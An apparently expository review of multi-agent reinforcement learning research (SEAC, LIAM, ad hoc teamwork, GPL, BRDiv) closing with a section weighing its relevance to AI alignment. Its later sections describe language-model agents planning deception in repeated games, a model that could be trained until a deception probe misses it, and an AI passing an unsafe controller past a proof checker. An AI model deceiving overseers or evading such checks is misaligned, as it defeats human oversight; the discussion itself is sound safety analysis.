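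Over 25 rounds, the best possible total is 250. With no penalty, all nine algorithms reached it, to within rounding error. With a penalty of 25 or more, all nine, including the more sophisticated ones, ended up with about 50, or 2 per round.

The remaining difficulty is credit assignment. Suppose two agents lift an item while a third walks into a wall, and all three receive the same reward. Walking into the wall now looks like a good idea. One remedy uses a counterfactual. It compares the value $Q$ of what the team did with the average value if agent $i$ had drawn its action afresh and everyone else had done the same:

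$$Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s)\,Q(s,a_i',a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ means the other agents' actions. If nothing the agent at the wall could have done would have mattered, its difference should be about zero. The COMA algorithm uses this difference. The reasoning is sound, but COMA was one of the worst performers in the benchmark, which Papoudakis and colleagues attribute to the high variance of its estimates of the difference.

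### Shared Experience Actor-Critic

Learning is slowest when rewards are rare. A warehouse robot that starts out moving at random earns no reward until it happens to pick up a requested shelf and carry it to the delivery point. When one robot succeeds, it would help if the others could learn from it too.

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a method, SEAC, that does this. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic $V$, which predicts future reward. When agent $k$ acts, agent $i$ can use its own critic to judge how much better the step turned out than expected:

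$$\delta_i^k=r_k+\gamma V(o_k';\theta_i)-V(o_k;\theta_i)$$

where $o_k$ and $o_k'$ are what agent $k$ observed before and after the step, and $\theta_i$ holds the weights of agent $i$'s critic. Agent $i$ then adjusts the weights of its policy, $\phi_i$, to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal L(\phi_i)=-\log\pi(a_i\mid o_i;\phi_i)\,\delta_i^i-\lambda\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid o_k;\phi_i)}{\pi(a_k\mid o_k;\phi_k)}\log\pi(a_k\mid o_k;\phi_i)\,\delta_i^k$$

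Without the sum, this is ordinary actor-critic learning, which makes an agent's own successful actions more likely. The sum adds the other agents' successes and failures, weighted by $\lambda$, which the team set to 1.

The fraction is an importance-sampling correction, like the one in Innes and Ramamoorthy's crash estimates. SEAC needs it because another agent generated the data. If robot 2 turns left at some spot with probability 0.8 and robot 1 would turn left there with probability 0.4, each of robot 2's left turns there gets half the weight. The critic's training uses the same correction.

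SEAC requires agents with the same kinds of observations and actions, and tasks where what one agent learns is useful to the others. The agents' rewards can differ.

The table gives final scores on six of the tasks. The warehouse score is the number of deliveries in 500 steps, and the foraging score is the share of food collected.

| Task | Independent learners | One shared policy | SEAC | QMIX | MADDPG |
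|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 2.04 |
| StarCraft battle | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Foraging, large grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Foraging, everyone must lift | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 20 | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 11 | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the larger warehouse, SEAC made 74% more deliveries than independent learners. Extra data can't fully explain this, because the shared policy also trained on every robot's experience and did worse than the independent learners. Christianos and colleagues think SEAC's robots improve at about the same pace but remain free to behave differently. When robots learned independently, one that caught on early could take all the requests, leaving the slower ones little to learn from. Most of the weighting fractions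 were between 0.5 and 1.5, so the policies were similar but not the same, which supports this account.

The paper's conclusion that SEAC outperformed leading algorithms in ten tasks is too strong. QMIX had a higher average than SEAC in one foraging task, though its results varied a lot, and MADDPG matched SEAC at catching prey. None of the algorithms won the StarCraft battle, in which SEAC's marines learned to run away. Still, SEAC needs little extra computation, adding just under 3% to the running time on average.

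### Which simple methods held up

New algorithms in this field usually come with experiments that favour them, so an even-handed comparison is valuable. The benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues covered 25 cooperative tasks: six versions of the matrix games, four navigation tasks, five StarCraft battles, seven foraging tasks and three warehouses. The team tuned each algorithm on one task in each environment, then ran it five times on every task. Excluding the tuning, the runs took 138,916 processor-hours, or about 16 years on a single core.

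The nine algorithms belong to three families:

- **Independent learning.** Each agent treats the others as part of the environment. IQL learns the value of each action from a store of past experience, while IA2C and IPPO are actor-critic methods that learn only from fresh experience.
- **Central critics.** The critic sees everyone's information during training, but each agent acts on its own observations afterwards. MAPPO is IPPO with such a critic. COMA, MADDPG and MAA2C also belong here.
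- **Value decomposition.** The team's value is built up from a value for each agent. VDN simply adds them, $Q_{\text{team}}=\sum_i Q_i$, and QMIX learns a more flexible way to combine them.

These are some of the scores, where higher is better.

| Task | IQL | IA2C | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, three agents, five items | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 20, four robots | 0.14 | 6.54 | 19.78 | 27.00 | 0.06 |
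| Chasing prey | 22.18 | 17.44 | 19.44 | 18.52 | 31.18 |
| StarCraft, "MMM2" | 13.69 | 10.70 | 11.37 | 17.78 | 18.40 |
| StarCraft, "3s_vs_5z" | 21.15 | 4.42 | 19.36 | 18.17 | 16.04 |

IA2C and IPPO performed surprisingly well for methods that do not address the multi-agent problem. IA2C was at or near the top in every foraging task, where an agent can do quite well by walking to the nearest food and trying to lift it. Independent learners fell behind in tasks where agents saw little and had to coordinate closely, such as the larger warehouse, where four robots can block each other in the aisles. Giving IPPO a central critic raised its score there from 19.78 to 27.

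IQL was weaker, probably because of non-stationarity. It learns from stored experience of how teammates behaved earlier in training, and their behaviour has since changed. QMIX did well in StarCraft but learned almost nothing in the warehouse, where rewards were too rare. The paper reports that value decomposition matched or beat everything else in most tasks outside the warehouse. But those tasks include the six matrix games, where nearly all the algorithms tied, and both VDN and QMIX fell clearly short in five of the seven foraging tasks.

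Two choices in the design favoured IA2C, IPPO and MAPPO. Algorithms that can't reuse old data got ten times as much experience as the others to make up for it. That is fair if simulation is fast, but not if every trial adds wear to a real robot. In these results, all the agents also shared one network, which received each agent's identity as an input, so even the "independent" learners pooled their experience to some extent.

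SEAC wasn't among the nine. MAPPO's warehouse scores are slightly higher than SEAC's, but the set-ups clearly differed, since independent actor-critic learners scored 13.75 in one study and 6.54 in the other. Only a direct comparison could show which is better.

The general warning about fashionable algorithms still holds. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) built on the Edinburgh software and added tasks such as pushing boxes and cooking together, some with images as input. Many algorithms that excelled at StarCraft and simulated football did worse than standard methods on these tasks.

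### Modelling another agent

None of the algorithms in the benchmark explicitly predicts what a particular teammate will do. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys methods that do. It defines a model as a function that takes part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or whether it is "aggressive".

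The oldest example, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and predicts an agent's next action from how often it has chosen each action before. If a partner in the coordination game has played A in seven of ten rounds, the model predicts A with probability 0.7, so playing A has an expected payoff of 7. More elaborate models let the prediction depend on the situation, or work out which of several known agent types best fits the evidence. Goal recognition, which IGP2 applies to other drivers, is another branch.

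Most methods assume that the modeller can see what the other agent sees and does. The survey listed learning a model without such a view as an open problem, and an Edinburgh method called LIAM tackles part of it. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train it as follows:

1. An encoder, a network with a memory, reads the agent's own observations and past actions and compresses them into a short list of numbers:

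$$z_t=f_w(o_{1:t},\,a_{1:t-1})$$

2. A decoder tries to reconstruct from $z_t$ what the other agent is observing, $\tilde o_t$, and doing, $\tilde a_t$. Training reduces its errors over an episode of $H$ steps:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(f^{o}(z_t)-\tilde o_t\big)^2-\log f^{\pi}(\tilde a_t\mid z_t)\Big]$$

3. The agent's policy receives $z_t$ along with its current observation, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning at the same time.

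The other agent's observations and actions serve only as training targets for the decoder, which the team discards after training. At run time, the agent has only the encoder and its own observations and past actions.

In one test game, two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they have to send messages. Reconstructing the other agent's view can help because that view includes the agent's own colour. In one episode, the reconstruction didn't clearly point to any colour at first, but by step 7 it pointed to blue, and the agent set off towards the blue landmark. After about ten steps of trying messages and watching the reaction, it switched to red, which was correct. Over many episodes, LIAM identified both the colour and the other agent's actions more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

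The team compared LIAM with an agent that had no explicit model of the other agent in the game, and with one that could see everything the other agent saw and did. In all three test games, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of the fully informed agent, and in some cases nearly equal. The team reported the results as learning curves, so there is no single figure for the gap. LIAM predicted the other agent's actions less accurately in the foraging and chase games, where that agent was often out of sight.

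LIAM's gains seem to come from reconstructing the other agent's actions and observations. Its returns were clearly lower when the decoder reconstructed only one of these, and lowest when it predicted only the controlled agent's own data.

An important limit is that the other agents in each game followed one of ten fixed policies, and the reported rewards come from playing against the same ten used in training. LIAM learned to tell these policies apart and respond to them, which is easier than cooperating with an agent whose policy it has never encountered.

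### Agents that hide their aims

Modelling another agent gets harder if that agent knows it is being modelled. Albrecht and Stone note that the vast majority of plan recognition methods assume it doesn't know, a setting researchers call "keyhole" recognition.

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. Paper should then win an average of 0.4 points a round. But if the opponent played rock that often as bait, it can switch to scissors and win every round until the model reflects the change.

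One response is for an agent to model how the other agent models it. If I expect you to expect paper and play scissors, I play rock. An agent using recursive reasoning does this to a fixed depth. It has to assume that the other agent is rational and reasons less deeply, and it loses again if the other agent reasons one level deeper. The survey cites an analysis of human play in which people reasoned to an average depth of about 1.5, and experiments with artificial agents in which reasoning deeper than 2 levels brought no significant benefit.

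Another response is to limit the losses from a wrong model. An agent that plays the three moves at random can't be exploited, but it wins nothing on average. One that plays paper half the time and randomly otherwise would win 0.2 a round on average if its model is right and lose at most 0.5 if it is wrong. The survey describes several methods that make this kind of trade-off. An agent can also test its model statistically and fall back on the safe strategy if the predictions keep failing.

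A patient deceiver defeats the statistical test. Let $o$ be everything an agent has observed of its partner. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{deceiver}\mid o)}{P(\text{cooperator}\mid o)}=\frac{P(o\mid\text{deceiver})}{P(o\mid\text{cooperator})}\times\frac{P(\text{deceiver})}{P(\text{cooperator})}$$

If the deceiver behaves exactly like a cooperator until cheating pays, the middle fraction equals 1, so a suspicion of 1% is still 1% after a thousand faultless rounds. LIAM's encoder has the same limitation because it receives only those observations. Papoudakis and colleagues leave for future work the case of agents that try to deceive or exploit the model.

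An agent could instead do something that a deceiver and a cooperator would react to differently, such as leaving a tempting opportunity open. Albrecht and Stone list this kind of exploration among their open problems. Such exploration can change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways, and planning it many steps ahead takes too much computation in complex settings.

### When the other agent is a language model

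The survey's definition covers language-model agents unchanged. The interaction history would include the agent's messages and the software it ran, and a model of the agent might predict its next action or whether it will stay on task. A written chain of thought, if there is one, is further evidence, though it may omit the real reason for the agent's actions.

The methods themselves would be harder to apply to language models. LIAM only had to model ten fixed policies, whereas a language model with the same weights can behave very differently depending on its instructions, which the observer may not see. It may also change its behaviour within one conversation, and modelling changing behaviour was another of the survey's open problems. LIAM's inputs were short lists of numbers, and its designers expected trouble with images because a decoder can waste capacity on irrelevant details. Long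 texts could well cause the same problem.

Training would also need records of what the other agent saw. A company has those for its own agents, but usually not for another company's.

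## Ad hoc teamwork: cooperating with unfamiliar partners

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with teammates that an agent hasn't trained with and can't coordinate with in advance. For example, robots from two different companies may have to share a warehouse.

Two strangers walking toward each other in a corridor face an everyday version of the coordination game. They pass easily if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but otherwise they block each other. Skill at walking doesn't help unless each also knows the other's convention, the habit that determines which of several equally good options a person chooses.

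### The challenge of 2010

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged AI researchers to build a single agent that works well with unknown teammates on a task they can all contribute to. Their example is a group of strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist in a park. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check the cyclist's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language.

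The researchers control only one agent, so the test has to measure that agent and not the team. Stone and colleagues proposed this procedure for comparing two candidates:

1. Choose a task, and draw a team from a pool of possible teammates that can do it to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member at random.
3. Put each candidate in the empty place in turn and record the team's score.
4. Repeat, and add up the scores. The candidate with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool and that kind of task.

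A good teammate may also have to teach. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which two agents take turns to pull levers and share the winnings. One agent knows what every lever pays on average. Its partner doesn't, can't reach the best lever, and always pulls whichever of the other two has paid best so far. Suppose the levers pay 10, 8 and 3 on average, but bad luck has led the partner to prefer the worst one. The informed agent can demonstrate the middle lever instead of pulling the best one, which costs the team an average of 2 on that turn. If the partner then switches to the middle lever, the team gains an average of 5 each time the partner pulls it instead of the worst one.

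### How it differs from related problems

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions behind the problem. There is no coordination beforehand, the researchers can't change the teammates, and everyone shares a common goal, although teammates may have further goals that don't conflict with it. Four of the survey's eight authors were at Edinburgh. They also separate ad hoc teamwork from several related problems:

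- **Joint training** lets agents develop conventions together, like two colleagues who pass in the same corridor every day. Such agents often do badly with strangers.
- **Zero-shot coordination**, as the survey defines it, is a special case in which all agents receive identical rewards and the agent can't adapt during the encounter. Two strangers might both keep left because they had separately worked out the same rule. Other researchers use the term for almost any cooperation with a new partner.
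- **Agent modelling** supplies only predictions. An agent still has to choose a good response, and the same predictions could help it to beat an opponent.

### Graph-based Policy Learning

Teams can also change size while they work, as when more passers-by stop to help the cyclist. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, built a method for this, GPL. Three of the four authors were at Edinburgh, and Höpner was in Amsterdam. GPL works as follows:

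1. **Infer each teammate's type.** A network with a memory, like LIAM's encoder, condenses each teammate's behaviour into a short list of numbers. Nobody has to supply a list of possible types.
2. **Predict each teammate's next action.** A graph neural network treats every agent as a point connected to all the others, so its prediction for one agent can take the others into account. It applies the same weights to every point, which lets it handle any number of agents.
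3. **Estimate the value of what everyone does together.** GPL splits this joint value into a term for each agent and a term for each pair:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{j}Q_j(a_j\mid s)+\sum_{j\ne k}Q_{jk}(a_j,a_k\mid s)$$

4. **Average over the predictions.** If $i$ is the agent under the researchers' control and $q(a_j)$ is the predicted probability that teammate $j$ takes action $a_j$, the value of action $a_i$ is:

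$$\bar Q(s,a_i)=Q_i(a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\sum_{a_j}q(a_j)\big[Q_j(a_j)+Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\big]+\sum_{j,k\ne i}\sum_{a_j,a_k}q(a_j)\,q(a_k)\,Q_{jk}(a_j,a_k)$$

The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Splitting the value of a joint action into terms for single agents and pairs of agents saves a lot of computation. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions, and that number grows exponentially with team size, while the number of single and pairwise terms grows only with the square of team size.

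Suppose our agent is hunting with teammates A and B, and there is prey to the north and to the south. In this invented example, hunting the same prey as a teammate is worth 4 for each such teammate, and the longer walk south costs 1. GPL predicts that A will go north with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. The terms that depend on our agent's choice are:

$$\text{north: }\;4\times0.9+4\times0.3=4.8$$

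$$\text{south: }\;-1+4\times0.1+4\times0.7=2.2$$

The agent goes north. If A then leaves the team, A's terms disappear from the sum. North is now worth 1.2 and south 1.8, so the agent turns south to join B without retraining.

The terms for A and B alone are the same whichever way our agent goes, so they can't affect its choice. They matter during training because they let GPL credit a teammate for a reward that the teammate earned.

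The split can't represent every task exactly. If an item takes three agents to lift, no sum of single and pairwise terms gives the right value for every combination of actions. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the split can lower performance under some reward functions.

### What GPL achieved

The researchers tested GPL on three games. The first, level-based foraging, is the group's usual food-collecting game. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters have to close in on moving prey, and a hunter that approaches alone receives a small penalty. In FortAttack, the agent helps to defend a fort against attackers, and both sides can shoot. Teams had up to three members in training and up to five in the tests.

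The table gives average test scores. "Graph network with predictions" received the same kind of action predictions as GPL but only as extra inputs. MADDPG trained a whole team together, and the researchers then placed one of its agents among the test teammates.

| Game | GPL | Plain Q-learning | Graph network | Graph network with predictions | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2.32 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 1.80 | 0.91 |
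| Wolfpack | 36.36 | 20.57 | 8.88 | 30.87 | 19.20 |
| FortAttack | 14.20 | −3.51 | 7.01 | 8.12 | −4.83 |

GPL led in all three games, though its margin over the plain graph network in foraging was within the range of uncertainty. A second version of GPL, which chose actions with some randomness, scored slightly higher in every game.

The biggest relative gain was in FortAttack, and Rahman and colleagues offer a good explanation. An ordinary learner has to hit an attacker itself before it learns that shooting helps, and this rarely happens early in training. GPL uses the same network for every pair of agents, so it can learn from a teammate's successful shot that a defender benefits from shooting an attacker within range. The value GPL gave to such shots rose with its score (correlation 0.85), which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

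MADDPG's low scores are weaker evidence against joint training than they seem, because GPL had trained with the types of teammate used in the tests, while MADDPG's agents had trained only with one another.

GPL's tests give only limited evidence about how it would work with strangers. The teams were larger than in training and combined the types in new ways, but each teammate's type came from the same pool. LIAM's tests had the same limit. GPL also relied on a full view of the game, a restriction that *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) later relaxed.

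### Partners that only look different

To prepare an agent for partners that behave in new ways, researchers need a good set of training partners. Experts can write these by hand, but only if they know how unfamiliar partners are likely to behave.

An easy alternative is to train several partners from different random starting points and hope they turn out differently. Suppose an agent and its partner earn a reward by meeting in any of four corners, and each of four training partners settles on a corner at random. The chance that the partners cover all four corners is $4!/4^4$, or about 9%. Usually no partner chooses at least one of the corners, and an agent trained with those partners may never learn to go there.

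Other methods deliberately make the partners' movements as different as possible, but different movements don't always call for different replies. Here is the corridor again, with three possible partners and a score of 10 for passing safely:

| Partner | Agent keeps left | Agent keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps left throughout | 10 | 0 |
| Weaves about, then keeps left | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps right throughout | 0 | 10 |

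The weaver and the steady left-keeper take very different paths, but the best reply to both is to keep left. An agent that trains only with those two learns only that reply and collides with anyone who keeps right.

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues call such differences superficial in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022). Their method, BRDiv, evaluates a set of partners by how much the best responses to them differ. Rahman had moved to the University of Texas at Austin, and his three co-authors were at Edinburgh.

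BRDiv trains each partner together with a best reply to it. Let $C_{ij}$ be the score when partner $i$ meets the best reply to partner $j$. The method looks for partners that maximise:

$$\sum_i C_{ii}+\sum_{i\ne j}\big[(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+(C_{ii}-C_{ji})\big]$$

The first sum is high if every partner does well with its own reply, which discourages useless partners. The second is high if each reply does badly with the other partners. For the steady left-keeper and the weaver, every $C_{ij}$ is 10, so the total is $20+0=20$. For the left-keeper and the right-keeper, a mismatched reply scores zero, so the total is $20+40=60$. BRDiv would therefore choose the second pair, which teaches both replies.

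The researchers trained an agent with each method's partners and tested it with partners it hadn't met. Some of the new partners followed hand-written rules, and others came from the competing methods. BRDiv's agents did best overall in the corner-meeting game and in foraging. In foraging, BRDiv's six partners learned the six possible orders for collecting three items, which are the differences an agent has to adapt to. Sets of partners with higher BRDiv scores also tended to produce better agents, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 in the two games.

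In a cooking game, BRDiv did worse than competing methods when paired with the hand-written partners, many of which could do only part of the job, such as preparing the ingredients or delivering the dish. BRDiv trains each partner to score highly with its own best-response agent, so the agents that learn from these partners get little practice with incompetent ones. This could be a serious weakness for a home kitchen robot, which will often have to work with people who are tired, distracted or new to the recipe.

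### Minimum coverage sets

BRDiv can also miss competent partners. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) first state more clearly what an agent needs to learn. A coverage set contains a best reply to every possible partner. It is minimum if removing any reply would leave some partner without a best reply. In the corridor, the minimum coverage set is "keep left" and "keep right". All three authors were in Texas, so this isn't Edinburgh work, although it continues the Edinburgh research.

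Their counterexample is a version of the corner-meeting game in which agents can earn something even if they finish in different corners:

| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent at A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent at B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent at C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Agent at D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best reply is always to join the partner, so the minimum coverage set has four members. But under BRDiv, a set with one partner at each corner scores 156, while a set with two at A and two at B scores 200. BRDiv prefers the duplicates because A and B give higher rewards and a mismatch between them gives none. Rahman and colleagues proved that changing the fixed weight on the second sum can't correct this. An agent trained with the duplicates never learns to join a partner at C, where it could get 8 instead of 6.

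Their method, L-BRDiv, still tries to maximise the partners' scores with their own replies, but it replaces the fixed weight with conditions. If $R_{ij}$ is the score of reply $i$ with partner $j$, every pair of different $i$ and $j$ must satisfy:

$$R_{ii}\ge R_{ji}+\tau,\qquad R_{ii}\ge R_{ij}+\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small margin, 0.5 in this game. Two partners at A fail, because each one's reply scores 10 with the other. Partners at all four corners pass, because even at C the matching reply scores 8 and no mismatch scores more than 6. During training, the method puts more weight on any condition that the partners break and reduces the weight once they meet it.

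L-BRDiv found all four corners in this game, and its agents did clearly better than BRDiv's in three of the four games tested. The exception was the original corner-meeting game, where mismatches earn no reward and BRDiv already works. In foraging, L-BRDiv found five of the six collecting orders in all but one run, in which it found four.

In every game, the researchers also helped L-BRDiv by setting it to generate exactly as many partners as there were replies in the minimum coverage set. Nobody would know that number in a real kitchen or warehouse.

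### Are the test partners really strangers?

The main objection to these experiments is that the test partners come from the same kind of process as the training partners. In L-BRDiv's foraging test, six of the eight hand-written partners follow the six collecting orders that the method is meant to discover, and the other two go to the nearest or the furthest item. Both the theory and the test reflect the researchers' understanding of how the game could vary. A stranger might do something that neither includes, such as changing the order halfway or standing still to see what the agent does.

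The tests are still useful for comparing methods, because every method was tested with the same partners and the hand-written ones were not used in training. But Stone and colleagues' procedure ranks agents only for a given pool of teammates, so a good result with partners written by the researchers doesn't establish how an agent would do with people or with robots from another company.

Partners from independent sources would make a stronger test. Stone and colleagues suggested pick-up football games between robots from different teams, and the RoboCup robot football competition later ran a drop-in contest of this kind. Mirsky and colleagues also cite work in which the teammates were programs that a large class of students had written for an assignment. Students make mistakes that a researcher might not think to include.

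### Playing with people

Recent tests with people have mostly used versions of *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute rounds with agents trained by several methods. The agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the paper attributes to the players' varying experience of the game. The paper's proposed method, which trains agents with a variety of imperfect partners, improved scores with people and reduced how often players got in each other's way. Like BRDiv's difficulties in the cooking game, this result suggests that agents need practice with partners who play badly.

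*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, partly to see how well agents adapt during a game. A one-minute game would give an agent little time to learn a stranger's habits. Each person played with three different agents in random order and then rated trust, coordination and how smoothly the team worked. These ratings matter because a team can score well even when the person does all the adapting.

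*Overcooked* may be a poor test of cooperation with new partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025, all at Oxford) traced most failures with new partners to situations that the agents hadn't encountered in training. An agent could therefore improve by training on more situations, without getting better at working out what its partner is doing. The new version includes tasks in which experience of every situation isn't enough, and some in which the partners have to develop a way of signalling as they play. The 2026 study with 40 people used the older version.

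Even a wide range of partners may not be enough. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) proposes that an agent should also influence its teammates, much as the informed lever-puller does. It includes a study with people, but its simulated robustness tests again used artificial partner styles.

### Language models as teammates

Language models could help an agent recognise its partner. *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025), from the University of Texas at San Antonio, used a language model to read a short record of a partner's play in *Overcooked* and decide what type of player it was. Giving the model similar examples to compare made the agent adapt better. The language model does the same job as GPL's first network, but gives its answer in words that a person can check.

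In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), up to three agents worked with a human in simulated households. A language model predicted upcoming chores, and the agents corrected its predictions using their own knowledge of the household. They also learned to predict their teammates' behavior from limited data, which matters because homes don't have large datasets of family routines.

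Language models can also be the teammates. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether they can work together in ordinary language without shared training for the task or an agreed way of communicating. Talking makes it easy for two people to pass in a corridor, since one can say "keep left". It helps less when volunteers are treating an injured cyclist and one of them wrongly claims to know first aid. Tests of language models as teammates should also pair models from different developers, because two copies of one model have the same weights and probably share many habits.

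## How far the work engages AI alignment

Alignment researchers worry about AI systems that don't share their users' goals, especially systems too capable for anyone to check properly. Though some of it may help, most of Edinburgh's work on trust isn't about this problem. Ad hoc teamwork, for example, assumes that teammates share a goal.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and funds safety research, has had to decide what counts as alignment research for the Alignment Project, an international grant programme it leads. Its *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two challenges. The first is to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if the systems try to, and the second is to design systems that don't try to do such things.

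A more accurate summariser doesn't meet either challenge by itself. But research can bear on alignment less directly, so it helps to ask four questions about it:

- Does the work aim at alignment?
- Does it consider a system whose goals may differ from its users' goals?
- Would the method still work if the system were more capable than the people or programs checking it?
- Do organisations concerned with alignment fund the work or use it?

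The table applies them to research from the earlier sections.

| Edinburgh research | Aims at alignment? | Considers a system with other goals? | Works if the system outclasses its checkers? | Link to an alignment organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries | No | No | Doubtful, since checkers already struggle with long texts | None known |
| Spectral editing | In its title | No | Doubtful, with almost no effect at 70B | None known |
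| SpARE | No | No | Unknown, tested only up to 9B | None known |
| Inverse scaling with longer reasoning | Partly | Partly, in questions about being switched off | It finds failures and doesn't prevent them | Anthropic fellowship |
| Goal recognition for driving | No | Only other drivers, whose goals are places on the road | Doubtful, since it expects sensible driving | None known |
| Ad hoc teamwork | No | No, it assumes a shared goal | Unknown | None known |

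A paper's title is a poor guide to its aim, because "alignment" in machine learning often just means getting a model to give the answers people prefer. The spectral editing paper uses the word in roughly that way. Its truthfulness tests covered common misconceptions and did not involve a model that was trying to mislead anyone.

### The case for counting trust research as alignment research

Someone could accept every entry in the table and still argue that the School's work belongs to alignment:

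1. To oversee an AI system, people need true reports from it and the real reasons for what it does.
2. Edinburgh's methods make reports more accurate and reveal more of the real reasons.
3. Those gains carry over to much more capable systems.
4. So Edinburgh's methods will help people to oversee much more capable systems, which is a large part of alignment.

Preventing harmful actions, the first of the Institute's two challenges, may not require truthful reports from the system. Nobody required the aircraft landing system in Lighthill's survey to produce explanations of its actions, and a locked door stops a robot regardless of what the robot reports about its plans.

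But honest reports would help a great deal with the many actions that people can't block. In *When Agents Lie*, language-model agents playing repeated games wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When agents broke their word, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plans already showed the intent to deceive in more than 90% of these cases. An overseer could have foreseen most of the deception by reading the plans, but not by reading the announcements alone. However, an agent that expected someone to read its plans might write less frankly, and written reasoning can omit the real reason anyway.

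Some of Edinburgh's methods improve reports, but mostly by reducing honest mistakes. A method that helps a model copy a name from a document doesn't stop it from lying about the document. SpARE can steer a model towards a false document as easily as a true one, because it isn't designed to make answers true. CEMA gets its reasons from IGP2's planner, which a language model doesn't have.

Reducing honest mistakes could still make lies easier to find. Suppose a model makes 100 honest mistakes and tells 5 lies, and a checker flags every false statement. Investigators then have 105 statements to look into, and only one in 21 is a lie. If a better method cuts the honest mistakes to 20 but leaves the 5 lies, they have only 25 statements to look into, and one in five is a lie.

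### Do the gains carry over to stronger systems?

The argument is weakest for future systems. The UK AI Security Institute considers today's methods for training and controlling AI systems "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". Edinburgh's own results give some reason to agree, since the gains from spectral editing, and most of the gains from DeCoRe, were smaller in larger models.

The trend isn't conclusive. Researchers tuned these methods mostly on small models because large ones are expensive to study, and someone with more computing power might find better settings for the large ones.

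A more basic difficulty is that most of the methods need a judge who knows more than the model. The fact-checkers for summaries had trouble with swapped causes and reordered events, even in text that a patient reader could follow. If a future system summarises a proof or a chemical process that no human expert understands, nobody can supply the labels to train a checker or notice when it is wrong.

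The model may also adapt to the checker. A developer might train a model until a probe no longer detects signs of deception in its activations. The developer then can't tell from the probe whether the model has stopped deceiving people or now deceives them in a way the probe misses. This problem didn't arise with Edinburgh's probes for knowledge conflicts because nobody was training the model to get past them.

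A checker doesn't have to be cleverer than the system it checks if it has some other advantage. AXIS, for example, can rerun a simulation with one circumstance changed to see what the car would have done, which investigators can't do with a human suspect. Researchers can also read a model's activations without the model's cooperation.

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A solved sudoku takes a minute to check however long it took to solve. Milner's LCF relies on the same asymmetry, and its small kernel would still check a proof from a system far more capable than its users.

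The carry-over claim does not hold in general, but it may well hold for machine-checked proof. Edinburgh has long specialised in this area, which is also the subject of the School's grant most clearly about alignment.

### ARIA's grant for world models and proofs

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with the agency's concern, stated in *Safeguarded AI*, that very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI. Ohad Kammar of Edinburgh led one of the programme's theory teams, which worked on the "core representation underlying safeguarded AI".

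The theory teams had to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write down four things. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, these were world models, probabilistic specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates. For a warehouse robot, they would fit together like this:

1. Engineers write a world model $W$, a mathematical description of the warehouse and of how people and objects in it can move.
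2. They write a specification $\varphi$, such as "the robot doesn't touch anyone during a shift", and the largest failure probability they will accept, $\varepsilon$.
3. An AI system produces a controller $C$ for the robot, along with a certificate, which is an argument that

$$P(\varphi\mid C,W)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

4. A simpler program checks the certificate. If any step is invalid, the engineers don't install the controller.

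The engineers don't need to know what the AI system was trying to do when it wrote the controller. To cause an accident deliberately, the system would have to produce an unsafe controller and a proof of safety that passes the checker. It could do that only by exploiting a mistake in the checker, the specification or the world model.

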